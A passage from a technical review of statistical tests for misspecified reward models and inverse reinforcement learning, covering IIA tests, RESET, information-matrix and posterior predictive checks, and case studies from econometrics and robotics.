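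A practical alternative is to estimate the variance of the difference directly. For a large reward model, an analyst could pick one summary, such as the average score gap between long and short versions of the same answer, and compute it for two models trained on different datasets. Repeating this on resampled groups of raters would show how much the difference varies by chance. This takes a lot of compute, since each repetition means training two models, but it does not require either model to be statistically efficient.

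### Removing options

The Boltzmann-rational model has the same formula as the multinomial logit model in economics. It implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (McFadden and Hausman, 1984) turned Hausman's idea into a test of IIA, usually called the Hausman–McFadden test. The analyst fits the model to all the data, then discards everyone who chose a particular option, removes that option from everyone else's list, and refits the model. Under IIA, both fits estimate the same weights, and the fit to all the data is the efficient one.

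Stata's manual illustrates a violation with four ways of getting to work: train, bus, Ford and Chevrolet. If the price of the Ford rises, most people who give it up will probably switch to the Chevrolet, so the odds of choosing the Chevrolet over the train depend on the Ford's price, which violates IIA. The model instead predicts that people who give up the Ford will switch to the other three options in proportion to each option's existing share. The full fit uses the Ford's price and the restricted fit does not, so their weights can diverge.

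That mechanism works only if prices or other features vary between choices. If everyone faces the same four options and the model has only one score per option, both fits exactly reproduce the observed ratio of Chevrolet drivers to train passengers. They agree whatever the truth is, so the test has no power.

When people compare pairs, they face different menus, so the test can work without any features. In the three-item cycle, where each item beats the next 70% of the time, fitting all the data gives A and B equal scores. Removing C leaves only the comparisons between A and B, which put A ahead by 0.85. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard errors of the A–B difference are about 0.163 with all the data and 0.218 without C, and H is about 34. The chance of a value that large under the Bradley–Terry model is far below one in a million.

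A reward learner could run the same check by asking raters to choose the best of four responses, fitting the reward to those choices, and refitting with one response removed. It is best to remove a close substitute for one of the others, such as a paraphrase. Since the designer controls what raters see, a better experiment is to show some raters the menu without the paraphrase and measure which responses gain its share of the choices.

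### How reliable tests of IIA are

These tests have performed poorly in simulation studies. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, found that the size of the most common tests depends on the structure of the explanatory variables. They concluded that tests that refit the model to a restricted choice set are "unsatisfactory for applied work".

Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, simulated choices among four options. At a nominal 5% level, the Hausman–McFadden test rejected a correct model 15% of the time with 400 choices and 8% with 10,000. They then adjusted the cut-off so that the test rejected a correct model 5% of the time, and measured how often it rejected wrong models. When the options formed two pairs of substitutes, the test rejected 25% of the time with 1,000 choices and 69% with 4,000. When people's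 tastes varied instead, it rejected only 7% of the time with 1,000 choices and 49% with 10,000.

Fok and Paap's preferred alternative uses the fact that, under IIA, each pair of options follows a two-way logit model with the same weights. Four options give six pairs, and therefore more equations than weights. The test checks whether one set of weights can satisfy all the equations. Its size stayed close to 5% at every sample size, and with 1,000 choices it rejected 80% of the time in the case with substitutes. Varied tastes were harder to detect, and the test rejected 16% of the time. A reward learner with best-of-four choices could use this test directly, at least for a reward with a modest number of weights.

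They also tried a Hausman test that compares weights from the pairs with weights from the full choices. The design is appealing for a reward learner because no one has to decide which option to remove, but the test rejected a correct model too often, even with 10,000 choices.

Some of the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the tests. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved lower bounds on the data that any test needs. They consider a test that must detect every violation of at least a given size δ, where δ is the largest gap between the true probability of any event and its probability under the closest model that satisfies IIA. If the test covers every possible menu of n items, the number of choices it needs grows at least as fast as

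√n · 2^(n/2) / (log(n)^(5/2) · δ²).

For large n, this roughly doubles with every two items added, because a violation can be confined to a single menu and the number of menus grows exponentially. Twenty items form more than a million menus of two or more items.

The bound for pairs alone is much smaller, growing in proportion to n/δ². Practical tests are therefore still possible, although a lower bound cannot guarantee that one exists. This case is more relevant because most reward models learn from pairs.

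Seshadri and Ugander also note that a test is meaningless if the menus form no cycles, because every pattern of choices then satisfies IIA. If a language model dataset contains one comparison per prompt, between two responses that appear nowhere else, giving each response its own score can fit any pattern of choices. Any testable restriction must then come from the network, which scores all the responses with the same parameters.

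Repeated questions with overlapping menus make testing much easier. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked many people the same questions about which of several foods was most similar to a target food. One of their tests fits the best model that satisfies IIA, then adds up the squared differences between observed and predicted counts, each divided by the predicted count. The total follows a chi-square distribution if IIA holds. They found clear violations, which were nearly as strong in randomly assembled menus as in menus designed to provoke them.

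Pooled choices can violate IIA even when each group satisfies it, so Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether their participants behaved like a single population. They did, which suggests that the menus caused the violation. The participants chose by similarity, not preference, but the formula tested is the one reward learners use.

### Adding powers of the fitted values

RESET, the regression specification error test, needs only one dataset and one model. It comes from Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for specification errors in classical linear least-squares regression analysis*. In the linear version, the analyst fits an outcome y to some features and obtains a fitted value ŷ for each observation. The analyst then fits a larger model that also includes powers of ŷ, usually the square and the cube:

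y = w·x + a·ŷ² + b·ŷ³ + error.

If the true relation is linear, the estimates of a and b should differ from zero only by chance. An F-test checks whether the added terms reduce the squared errors by more than chance would explain.

The slides *Regression Specification Error Test (RESET test)* reproduce an example from Jeffrey Wooldridge's econometrics textbook, in which a linear model predicts house prices from lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms. RESET rejects this model at the 5% level (F = 4.67, p = 0.012). When the price and both areas are in logs, RESET no longer rejects the model at that level (F = 2.57, p = 0.083). The test therefore favours the log model, in which a given percentage change in lot size or floor area changes the predicted price by a fixed percentage.

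The linear version applies unchanged to a reward learner trained on numerical ratings, with ŷ as the fitted reward. A learner trained on comparisons needs a logit version. Let r(A) and r(B) be the fitted rewards of responses A and B, and let η = r(A) − r(B) be the fitted log-odds that A wins. Adding η² is unsuitable because swapping the labels of the two responses reverses the sign of the log-odds but leaves η² unchanged, so its coefficient would mostly measure whether people favour whichever response comes first.

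Two other terms do reverse sign when the labels swap. The first, r(A)² − r(B)², is itself a difference of scores, so it tests whether a more flexible reward class would fit better. The second, η³, generally cannot be written as a difference of scores. It tests the behavioural model, under which a given score difference always gives the same log-odds. Because the two terms usually correlate, a significant coefficient on one suggests which assumption is wrong but does not establish it. Tang and colleagues also use added fitted scores to test the Bradley–Terry model on real preference data.

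The cubic term works well for the person who prefers A to B and B to C but presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts the log-odds at about 1.63 for neighbouring items and 3.27 for A against C, whereas the true log-odds are 2.20 for every pair. Replacing η with 1.57η − 0.084η³ reproduces all three true log-odds exactly. The cubic coefficient is negative because the choice probabilities level off as the score difference grows. By a standard approximation, about 55 comparisons of each pair would give the test 80% power at the 5% level.

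When the scores come from a large neural network, the analyst should estimate the added coefficients on comparisons that the network was not trained on, because training may already have fitted the scores to the training comparisons.

### What RESET misses

RESET detects curvature, but a missing feature need not produce any. Suppose raters care only about thoroughness, and a response's rating equals its thoroughness plus random noise. The reward class contains only length. In the training data, responses of any given length average 0.5 points of thoroughness per hundred words, so their average rating is also 0.5 points per hundred words. The learner gives length a weight of 0.5. The average ratings lie on a straight line, so powers of the fitted values add no explanatory power. RESET rejects this model no more often than a correct one, however many ratings there are.

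The general argument takes one line. Let the true reward be b·x + c·z, where x is in the reward class and z is not, and let the expected value of z given x be g·x. The expected rating given x is then

b·x + c·g·x = (b + c·g)·x.

This is linear in x, so the model describes average ratings perfectly. But its weight on x is wrong by c·g, because that weight also includes the effect of z.

The inferred reward still predicts ratings well as long as thoroughness and length are correlated. But a system that maximises it can pad its answers, which makes them longer but no more thorough. Correlated features in robot demonstrations cause the same problem.

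In the logit version, the omission can slightly distort the logistic curve, because the curve is averaged over the unexplained part of z, which makes some choices more extreme and others less so. If that part is normally distributed and shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged curve stays within about half a percentage point of an ordinary logistic curve with a slope about 15% lower. Detecting this difference would take a very large dataset, and the size of the difference does not depend on how badly the learner has misjudged length.

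Specification tests can also miss interactions between features. Castle and Hendry (2010), in *A Low-Dimension Portmanteau Test for Non-linearity*, describe a quadratic test, related to RESET, that has no power when the features are uncorrelated and the curvature comes only from a product of two of them. They consider this case of limited practical relevance. RESET has a similar weakness. Suppose a person likes a robot to move fast in an empty room and dislikes it just as much in a crowded one, so that speed has no effect on average. The fitted value then contains no speed term, and none of its powers contains the product of speed and crowding.

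Adding every product and power would close this gap, but Castle and Hendry count 55 quadratic and 220 cubic terms for ten features. Their test adds only 30 terms, because it first converts the features into uncorrelated combinations and then adds three functions of each. None of these additions helps with thoroughness and length, because the relation there is already linear.

Hausman's test can help if the analyst collects data that break the correlation between length and thoroughness. For example, raters could score pairs of responses that differ only in padding. Because length varies within each pair and thoroughness does not, these ratings would give length a weight near zero, compared with 0.5 from the original data. However, collecting such pairs requires someone to suspect length already.

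### The information-matrix test

Halbert White's 1982 paper on misspecified maximum likelihood also contains a general test that does not target a particular fault. The test compares two measures of how much information the data carry about a weight: the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. If the model is right, the two are equal on average, so a significant gap between them is evidence of misspecification.

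For a comparison with one feature, let x be the difference in the feature between the two responses, p the predicted probability that the first one wins, and y the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The slope contributed by this comparison is (y − p)·x, and the size of the curvature is p(1 − p)·x². The test therefore checks whether

[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]·x²

averages zero. In words, it checks whether squared prediction errors are as large as the model implies, with more weight on comparisons where the feature differs a lot. With several features, products of feature differences take the place of x².

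The information matrix test requires neither a second estimate nor a choice of added terms. It mainly detects variation between people. Andrew Chesher proposed in 1984 that it can be interpreted as a test for unobserved differences in people's preference weights, and *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* (Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, 2024) confirms this interpretation for those models. The test could therefore be used to detect hidden context, such as two groups of raters with different standards.

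Its best-known practical flaw is that it rejects correct models too often. In simulations by Amengual and colleagues with three options and 125 observations, a common version of the test rejected a correct model 96% of the time at a nominal 5% level. With 2,000 observations, it still did so 51% of the time. The cause is a noisy estimate of the statistic's variance. Using exact formulas for parts of that variance cut the rejection rate to 6–8%. Adding a bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model and uses them to set the cut-off for rejection, brought it to about 5%.

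The corrected test had useful but uneven power. When two equal groups weighed a feature differently, it rejected the model 26% of the time with 500 observations and 59% with 2,000. When individual weights followed a bell curve, it rejected the model 98% of the time with 500 observations. A later version of *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* explains how to obtain the test for models in which the options have features and everyone shares one set of weights. Reward models usually take this form.

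Although the test is general, it cannot detect the three-item cycle. For a comparison between two options, the expression in square brackets equals (y − p)(1 − 2p). The best fit to the cycle predicts p = 0.5 for every pair, so the expression is zero whichever option was chosen. RESET also fails on these data, because the fitted log-odds and their powers are all zero. The Hausman comparison, which gave a value of 34 with 100 comparisons per pair, detects the cycle because one of its two estimates ignores the third item.

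### A test on real drivers

Mai, Frejinger and Bastin (2014), in *A Misspecification Test for Logit Based Route Choice Models*, applied White's test to a model that is formally a case of inverse reinforcement learning. In their recursive logit model, a driver at each junction chooses the next stretch of road based on its immediate reward and the value of continuing from there. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, explains that recursive logit is equivalent to the soft-optimal model with deterministic dynamics, no discounting and a fixed destination.

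The data were 1,832 GPS-recorded car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 road links. The reward was a weighted sum of four features, including travel time, left turns and U-turns. An unrestricted reward could have fitted almost any driving behaviour, but this model had only four weights to explain more than 37,000 choices of link, so it made many predictions that a test could contradict.

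Mai and colleagues first ran the test on trips simulated from the model itself, using as many trips as in the real data. The test did not reject the model, with p-values of 0.98 and 0.99 for two versions of the statistic. On the real trips, the fuller version gave a p-value below one in a trillion. They then added a feature to correct for route overlap, which transport researchers widely suspect of causing misfit. The model fitted the trips significantly better, but the test rejected it just as strongly.

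The test covers the reward class and the behavioural model together, so the rejection does not show which is at fault. The reward could be missing a feature, or the routes could be correlated in a way that the overlap correction fails to capture. Mai and colleagues repeat White's advice to follow a rejection with tests aimed at particular faults. For these drivers, one such test would be to refit the weights using only trips whose plausible routes share few roads, and compare them with the weights from all the trips.

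## Checking a fitted reward by predicting behaviour

White's test rejected the model of Borlänge's drivers but gave little indication of what real drivers do differently. Comparing real trips with trips simulated from the model would be more informative. If real drivers cross a certain bridge on 30% of trips and simulated drivers cross it on 10%, the analyst learns that the model is wrong and where to look for the cause.

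### Comparing real and simulated behaviour

A posterior predictive check turns such a comparison into a test. Donald Rubin described the method in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended it in 1996. For a reward learner, the check has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function at random from the posterior.
2. Use the behavioural model to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one, with the same tasks or menus.
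3. Compute a chosen statistic T on the simulated data.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often T is at least as large in the simulated data as in the real data.

The resulting share estimates the tail probability

p = P(T(simulated) ≥ T(real) | real data).

A posterior predictive p-value close to 0 or 1 suggests misfit, because the real data would then be an outlier among the simulations (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024, *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*).

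For example, suppose people compare each pair in the three-item cycle 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70 times each. Let T be the total number of these "circular" wins, which is 210 out of 300. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives the three items nearly equal scores, so T averages 150 across simulated datasets, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The observed T is almost seven standard deviations above that average, and a million simulations would almost certainly never reach it.

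In the 1996 extension, the statistic can also depend on the reward drawn in step 1. For each draw, the analyst can measure how far the real counts are from those the reward predicts, then do the same for the simulated counts. This is useful when the natural measure of misfit is a distance from the model's predictions.

### The statistic decides what a check can find

The same cyclic data pass other checks, such as one where T is the number of comparisons that A wins. A wins 70 times against B and 30 times against C, so the observed value is 100. The fitted model also predicts 100, so p is about one half. Any other dataset would pass this check too, because maximum likelihood fitting sets the Bradley–Terry scores so that each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number.

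The log-likelihood, a common all-purpose statistic, does no better. When all three scores are equal, every choice has a probability of one half, so the log-likelihood of 300 choices is about −208 whatever people chose, and it is the same for real and simulated data.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Its maximum-entropy version models behaviour as soft-optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the economic and machine-learning literatures, give the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight as the feature's average total in the demonstrations minus the average total the model predicts. At the best weights the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. If left turns are a feature, simulated drivers will make as many left turns on average as real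 drivers, however badly the model describes them otherwise. The model will therefore pass a check on left turns by construction, but it could fail a check on bridge crossings if they aren't a feature.

A useful statistic measures something that the reward leaves out. In the earlier example, raters care about thoroughness but the reward class contains only length. Suppose the longer response is also the more thorough one in 75% of comparisons, and raters choose the more thorough response 90% of the time. The longer response then wins 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and the length-only model reproduces that figure exactly. But in data simulated from that model, the more thorough response wins only 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), compared with 90% in the real data. With 200 comparisons, that gap is about nine standard deviations. The predictive check can therefore find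 a kind of omission that RESET could not, provided that someone has thought to measure thoroughness.

Other statistics can detect differences between raters that pooling hides. Suppose half of the raters pick the longer response 90% of the time, the other half pick it 50% of the time, and each rater makes 20 comparisons. The pooled share is 70%, and the model again fits it perfectly. But the standard deviation of the raters' individual shares is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 in simulations where everyone has the same reward and the shares differ only by chance.

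If the reward class includes the log π reward, only a statistic that depends on history, such as how often people repeat their last action, could reveal a misfit. When an analyst tries many statistics, a few will look unusual by chance even if the model is right.

### Using the same data twice

A standard predictive check tests the model on the same data used to fit it. The fitted reward reflects chance patterns in that data, so the real statistic lies closer to the model's predictions than it should. Zafar and Nicholls note that, under a correct model, the p-values are therefore not spread evenly between 0 and 1. The check is conservative, meaning that a test with a nominal 5% cut-off usually rejects a correct model less than 5% of the time.

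The effect can be large. Suppose people have no preference among A, B and C, so that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and they again compare each pair 100 times. Let T be the number of times A beats B, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Because the scores are fitted to the same data, the difference between the observed T and the fitted model's prediction has a standard deviation of only about 2.9. Simulated values of T vary more, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, because they combine the randomness of choice with the uncertainty about the scores. To reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the observed T must exceed the prediction by about 10.6, which happens roughly 0.01% of the time.

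The check on the number of circular wins avoids this problem and rejects a correct model at close to the nominal rate. When the items have similar scores, adjusting the scores hardly changes the predicted total, so fitting the model can absorb little of the chance variation in it. Checks are most conservative for the statistics that the parameters can most easily match, which are also the least informative.

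The simplest fix is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. In the example, the analyst could predict the results of 100 new comparisons of A and B. The difference between the observed count and the prediction has a standard deviation of 6.5, the same as in the simulations, so the test has the right size. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) develops this approach, which checks whether simulated data resemble a new sample from the population rather than the sample used to fit the model.

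Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, study two versions of the split predictive check. A single split check fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest. A divided check cuts the data into several blocks, runs a split check within each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Splitting leaves less data for both fitting and testing. Other repairs keep the full dataset but need more computation or model-specific derivations. One of them simulates many datasets from the fitted model, repeats the fit and check on each, and measures how unusual the original p-value is among the simulated ones.

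To test whether a reward applies to new people, the analyst should hold out entire raters, because a random split puts judgements by the same person in both the training and test sets.

Many neural networks make predictions but provide no posterior to draw from. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, adapted the check to language models that receive a set of examples and predict the answer to a new case. The model generates many further examples, adding each one to the prompt before generating the next, and the resulting dataset stands in for one draw from the posterior. They proved that, under certain conditions, this gives the same p-value as an ordinary predictive check if the generated dataset is infinitely long. One condition is that the order of the examples does not matter. In practice the dataset must be finite, which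 adds an error that they did not analyse. One could run the same check on a language model that predicts a rater's next choice from earlier ones.

Zafar and Nicholls used a predictive check for a different purpose, to decide how quickly a misspecified model's uncertainty should shrink. They raised the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which weakens the influence of the data, and chose the lowest power that the check did not reject at the 10% level. This improved predictions in all their examples, which were about changes in word meaning. They call the work exploratory, though, and note that it is easy to construct cases where the method fails. One limit is that, in the three-item cycle, reducing the data's influence would widen the intervals around the three scores but leave the scores equal.

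### Menu effects in judgements of food

Corrêa and colleagues used a chi-square test and found violations of IIA when people judged which food was most similar to a target. They also ran a predictive check on the same choices. They selected photographs of 100 foods and recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant answered 20 questions, each showing one target food and three or four options.

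One survey used 20 handwritten pairs of questions, based on experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1977. The two questions in a pair had the same target and differed in one option. Each of the 207 participants saw only one question from each pair, and one pair was included to catch careless answers. The clearest violation of IIA came when the options were a raspberry, a kiwi and a third fruit. More people chose the kiwi when the third fruit was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a pear. This fits Tversky's explanation that people give more weight to a feature, here colour, when it helps divide the options into groups.

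For the other survey, they drew the options at random. Each of the 100 foods was the target of one four-option question and four three-option questions, each made by removing a different option from the four-option question. Each of the 500 questions received about 30 answers.

Their Bayesian model satisfies IIA by giving each food a single score for its similarity to the target. For the predictive check, they used the classical test's chi-square distance as the statistic. Both methods rejected IIA when Corrêa and colleagues combined the evidence from all targets:

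| Survey | Chi-square test, p | Predictive check, p |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten questions | 0.000015 | 0.041 |
| Random questions | 0.00002 | 0.0056 |

The predictive p-values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the chi-square p-values, as expected when a check uses the data twice. When Corrêa and colleagues tested each target separately and corrected for the number of tests, the smallest chi-square p-value was still significant in both surveys, but the smallest predictive p-value was not significant in either. In their simulations, IIA also had to be violated more strongly for the predictive check to reject it than for the chi-square test to do so.

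The Bayesian model has the advantage that it can measure the size of a violation. Corrêa and colleagues added a random adjustment to each food's score that could differ from menu to menu. For the handwritten questions, they estimated that the adjustments had a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 2.1 for the scores themselves. For the random questions, the figures were about 0.22 and 1.6. In both cases, the adjustments' standard deviation was about 14% of the scores'. Adding 0.29 to one food's score would change an even choice between two foods to about 57% to 43%.

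Some of this could be noise, since an estimated standard deviation can't be negative. The same model, fitted to simulated data that satisfied IIA, gave an average estimate of 0.049, well below the estimates from real people. The model with menu adjustments also passed the predictive check, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.52. Passing is weak evidence, because the check is conservative and the adjustments can absorb almost any difference between menus.

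Corrêa and colleagues also used a predictive check to test whether pooling different groups of people could explain the violations. They measured how surprising each participant's answers were, given how often everyone chose each option, and took the difference between the most and least surprising participants as the test statistic. For the 148 people who answered the four-option questions in the random survey, the check rejected a single population (p = 0.03), but it no longer did after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27).

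This check is good at detecting one eccentric participant, but it can miss a split between two large groups. Suppose half of the participants choose a pear over an orange 90% of the time and the other half do the reverse. The pooled shares are 50% each, so every answer is equally surprising and the statistic stays at zero. The result makes careless or unusual respondents an unlikely cause of the violations, but it is weaker evidence against differences in how people judge similarity. Measuring how much answers varied among people who saw the same pair of foods in several menus would have been a more direct test.

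### When a misfit is small enough

With enough data, almost any model fails a test of exact fit. Analysts can instead use an equivalence test to see whether the misfit is smaller than a margin they chose in advance. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check models of how people and language models play a strategic game.

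In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, and the employer, an algorithm that adapts to the player's choices, decides whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people and several groups of language-model agents played 150 rounds each. The researchers fitted several behavioural models. In the simplest learning model, players repeat whatever has worked. In the most sophisticated, called influence play, players predict the employer's next move and consider how their own choices will change what the employer expects.

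They first ranked the models by how well each predicted choices left out of the fit. They then took 2,000 draws from the winning model's posterior and used each draw to simulate the complete game for every player. For each of three statistics, all of which range from 0 to 1, they computed the difference between the simulated and real group averages. They accepted the model on a statistic if more than 97.5% of these differences were within 0.05 of zero, rejected it if fewer than 2.5% were, and otherwise left the question open.

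| Players | Winning model | Share of rounds worked: real / simulated | Share of rounds switched: real / simulated | Payoff: real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 0.336 / 0.352 | 0.455 / 0.479 | 0.545 / 0.524 |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 0.343 / 0.324 | 0.531 / 0.426 | 0.533 / 0.516 |
| DeepSeek, standard prompt | Repeat what paid off | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.004 / 0.066 | 0.359 / 0.542 |

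For people, the model passed on all three. An ordinary predictive check would have rejected it, because the 95% range of simulated switching rates (0.47 to 0.49) excluded the real rate of 0.455, and the range for payoffs also excluded the real payoff. The model passed because these misfits, though real, were smaller than the margin.

The DeepSeek agents show why even the top-ranked model needs to be checked against behaviour. The agents almost never worked, yet the top-ranked model simulated agents that worked in two thirds of rounds. It ranked first only because the other candidates predicted even less well. The ranking was also an easier test, because it scored each prediction given the agent's real history up to that round. In the simulations, the model had to continue from its own earlier choices, and its probability of working drifted upwards. Likewise, a model with a learned reward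 can predict a driver's next turn well at every junction and still generate whole routes that no driver would take.

Because the rules of the game fix the payoffs, these failures cast doubt mainly on the behavioural model. A reward learner usually has to infer the payoffs, so its failures could also come from getting the payoffs wrong.

Testing a model on the data used to fit it makes rejection harder in an ordinary check, so a rejection remains trustworthy. But it makes an equivalence test, which aims to show that the fit is good, too easy to pass. Sohail and colleagues checked each model on the same games they had fitted it to. Held-out games would have supported the acceptances more strongly, but the large failures would be convincing either way.

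Choosing the margin means judging how accurately the model must predict behaviour. Predictions within 0.05 may be accurate enough to forecast how often people will work, but that doesn't mean the inferred reward is accurate. Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in behaviour can accompany a large error in the reward.

### Explaining one man's bus engines

Economists inferred rewards from sequences of decisions more than a decade before machine-learning researchers began to study inverse reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it. Keeping it saved the price of a replacement but raised operating costs and the risk of a breakdown. Rust's null hypothesis was that Zurcher's decisions were optimal for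 some set of costs, which Rust could infer from the decisions.

The analysis used ten years of monthly mileage records for 104 buses, covering 60 engine replacements. Replacing an engine cost $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for a group bought in 1975. Yet Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles and more than 14 months earlier on average. Rust reasoned that operating costs must rise faster in the newer buses. This is plausible, but Rust had no operating-cost records to test it against. A model that infers operating costs separately for each group can explain early replacement in any group by assigning that group higher costs.

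Rust also tested whether Zurcher planned ahead, by comparing a model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 to a short-sighted one with a discount factor of zero. The evidence against the short-sighted model was modest, with p-values of about 0.03 for the three newest groups of buses and 0.05 for the fourth. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and repeated the tests. The estimates changed modestly, and the p-values were essentially the same.

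These p-values depend on the reward class. Rust used simple formulas for how operating costs rise with mileage. If the costs could take any value at each mileage, a short-sighted model of Zurcher could fit every possible pattern of replacements, because it would have one free cost to match each mileage's replacement rate. The test therefore rejects only the combination of short-sightedness and a particular shape of cost function. Zurcher's response to a sudden change in the price of engines could have shown whether he was short-sighted or forward-looking, because the two kinds of manager may behave alike at the old price but react differently to a new one.

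### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used a randomised policy change to test a behavioural model. In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school at least 85% of the time. For the evaluation, officials randomly assigned 320 rural villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. The payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of the average family's income, and included some aid that did not depend on schooling.

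In Todd and Wolpin's model, a married couple decides when to have children and whether each child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. The couple values consumption, having children, and the children's schooling and time at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated these preferences from families in the control villages and from families in the other villages before the programme began, so no family in the data had received the subsidy.

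The model could still predict the subsidy's effect because children's wages varied. A child who attends school gives up a wage, so schooling costs families more where wages are higher, and a subsidy lowers that cost. Todd and Wolpin used families' response to wages to predict their response to the subsidy, then compared the prediction with the difference between the two sets of villages. They report a close match. They later published the study as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

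Predicting the subsidy's effect is much stronger evidence for the model than fitting the original data well. Todd and Wolpin point out that economists often revise a model until it reproduces the statistics they care about, so matching those statistics is weak evidence that the model is right. They could not tune their model to the subsidy's effect in this way. Random assignment also made the two groups of villages alike on average, so a failed prediction would have suggested a fault in the model rather than a difference between the groups.

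The prediction could have been wrong if families in high-wage villages also cared less about education, because the estimated effect of wages would then have included the effect of that attitude. It could also have been wrong if parents treated a peso of subsidy differently from a peso of a child's earnings, because the model gives the two the same effect. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago built a model that allows the effects to differ, but they needed data from after the programme began to estimate it. Control families might also have expected to join the programme later and changed their behaviour in advance. In that case the model should have fitted worse in 1998 than in 1997, before the programme started, but it fitted about equally well in both years.

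Earlier attempts to forecast behaviour had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin describe a 1992 study by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise, who used data from before 1982 to predict how many workers at one firm would accept a new bonus for retiring. Their model of forward-looking workers predicted this better than a purely statistical one. In 1997, Michael Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's later occupations. Their forward-looking model did better than a statistical model for white-collar jobs but worse for blue-collar jobs, and a short-sighted version gave forecasts that were not credible.

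### Which changes a forecast can test

Held-out data from the same conditions are a weaker test. Rawat and Rust mention that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matched nearly 80% of held-out taxi driving in Pittsburgh. That accuracy is useful for navigation, but it does not alone show whether the model is correctly specified, because if drivers choose partly at random, even the true model might do no better. A log π reward would also do well on held-out data from the same conditions.

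New conditions reveal the flaw in the log π reward. It gives the future no value, so it predicts that people will behave exactly as before even if every action now leads somewhere else. It would be refuted if, for example, people changed their route because a bridge had closed. Other rewards that fit equally well in the original environment predict different responses. Rawat and Rust warn that using a normalisation to choose among them can lead to wrong predictions about new conditions.

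They nevertheless conclude that models with approximately correct assumptions can forecast well, citing Todd and Wolpin's experiment as an example. Another example is a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers, in which a model estimated from a control group predicted how a treatment group would respond in a field experiment. They also note that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the original behaviour. Testing such a prediction can reveal a mistake in the shared assumptions but can't help choose among the rewards.

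A successful forecast supports using a fitted reward only to predict responses to similar changes. The Mexican experiment changed the price of schooling, so it tested the model's account of how parents trade income against education. It was a less direct test of the model's assumptions about fertility, which Todd and Wolpin used to predict family sizes long after the experiment ended.

In robotics, the change may be to the machine itself. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled two of its legs. With one method, the learned reward depended on how the original body moved, and the ant failed completely. With another, designed to separate the reward from the dynamics, the ant learned to crawl.

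## Robots that estimate how well they understand a person

Predictive checks and field experiments need a sizeable dataset and an analyst to choose what to compare. A robot working beside a person has neither. It may see only a few seconds of walking or a single push on its arm before it must decide how far to trust its model of that person. Some robotics research has the robot estimate the confidence parameter β from the Boltzmann-rational model as it works, and uses the estimate as a warning sign that the robot's model of the person may be unreliable.

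### Predicting where someone will walk

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small quadcopter sharing a room with a person on foot. The robot assumed the person wanted to reach a known place by the shortest route, and it used the Boltzmann-rational formula to predict each step. Researchers usually fix the formula's parameter β in advance and interpret it as the person's degree of rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead had the robot estimate β from the person's movements, and interpreted it as how well the model described that person at that moment.

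Suppose the person steps around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about. If β is fixed at a high value, the robot keeps predicting a straight walk to the goal and may fly too close. If the robot estimates β instead, the detour is evidence against high values, so the robot's predictions spread out in all directions and it stays further away.

The robot needs only about ten candidate values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the person's movements, and between movements it evens the probabilities out slightly so that old observations gradually lose influence. If the person could be heading for any of several goals, the robot keeps a probability for every pair of goal and β.

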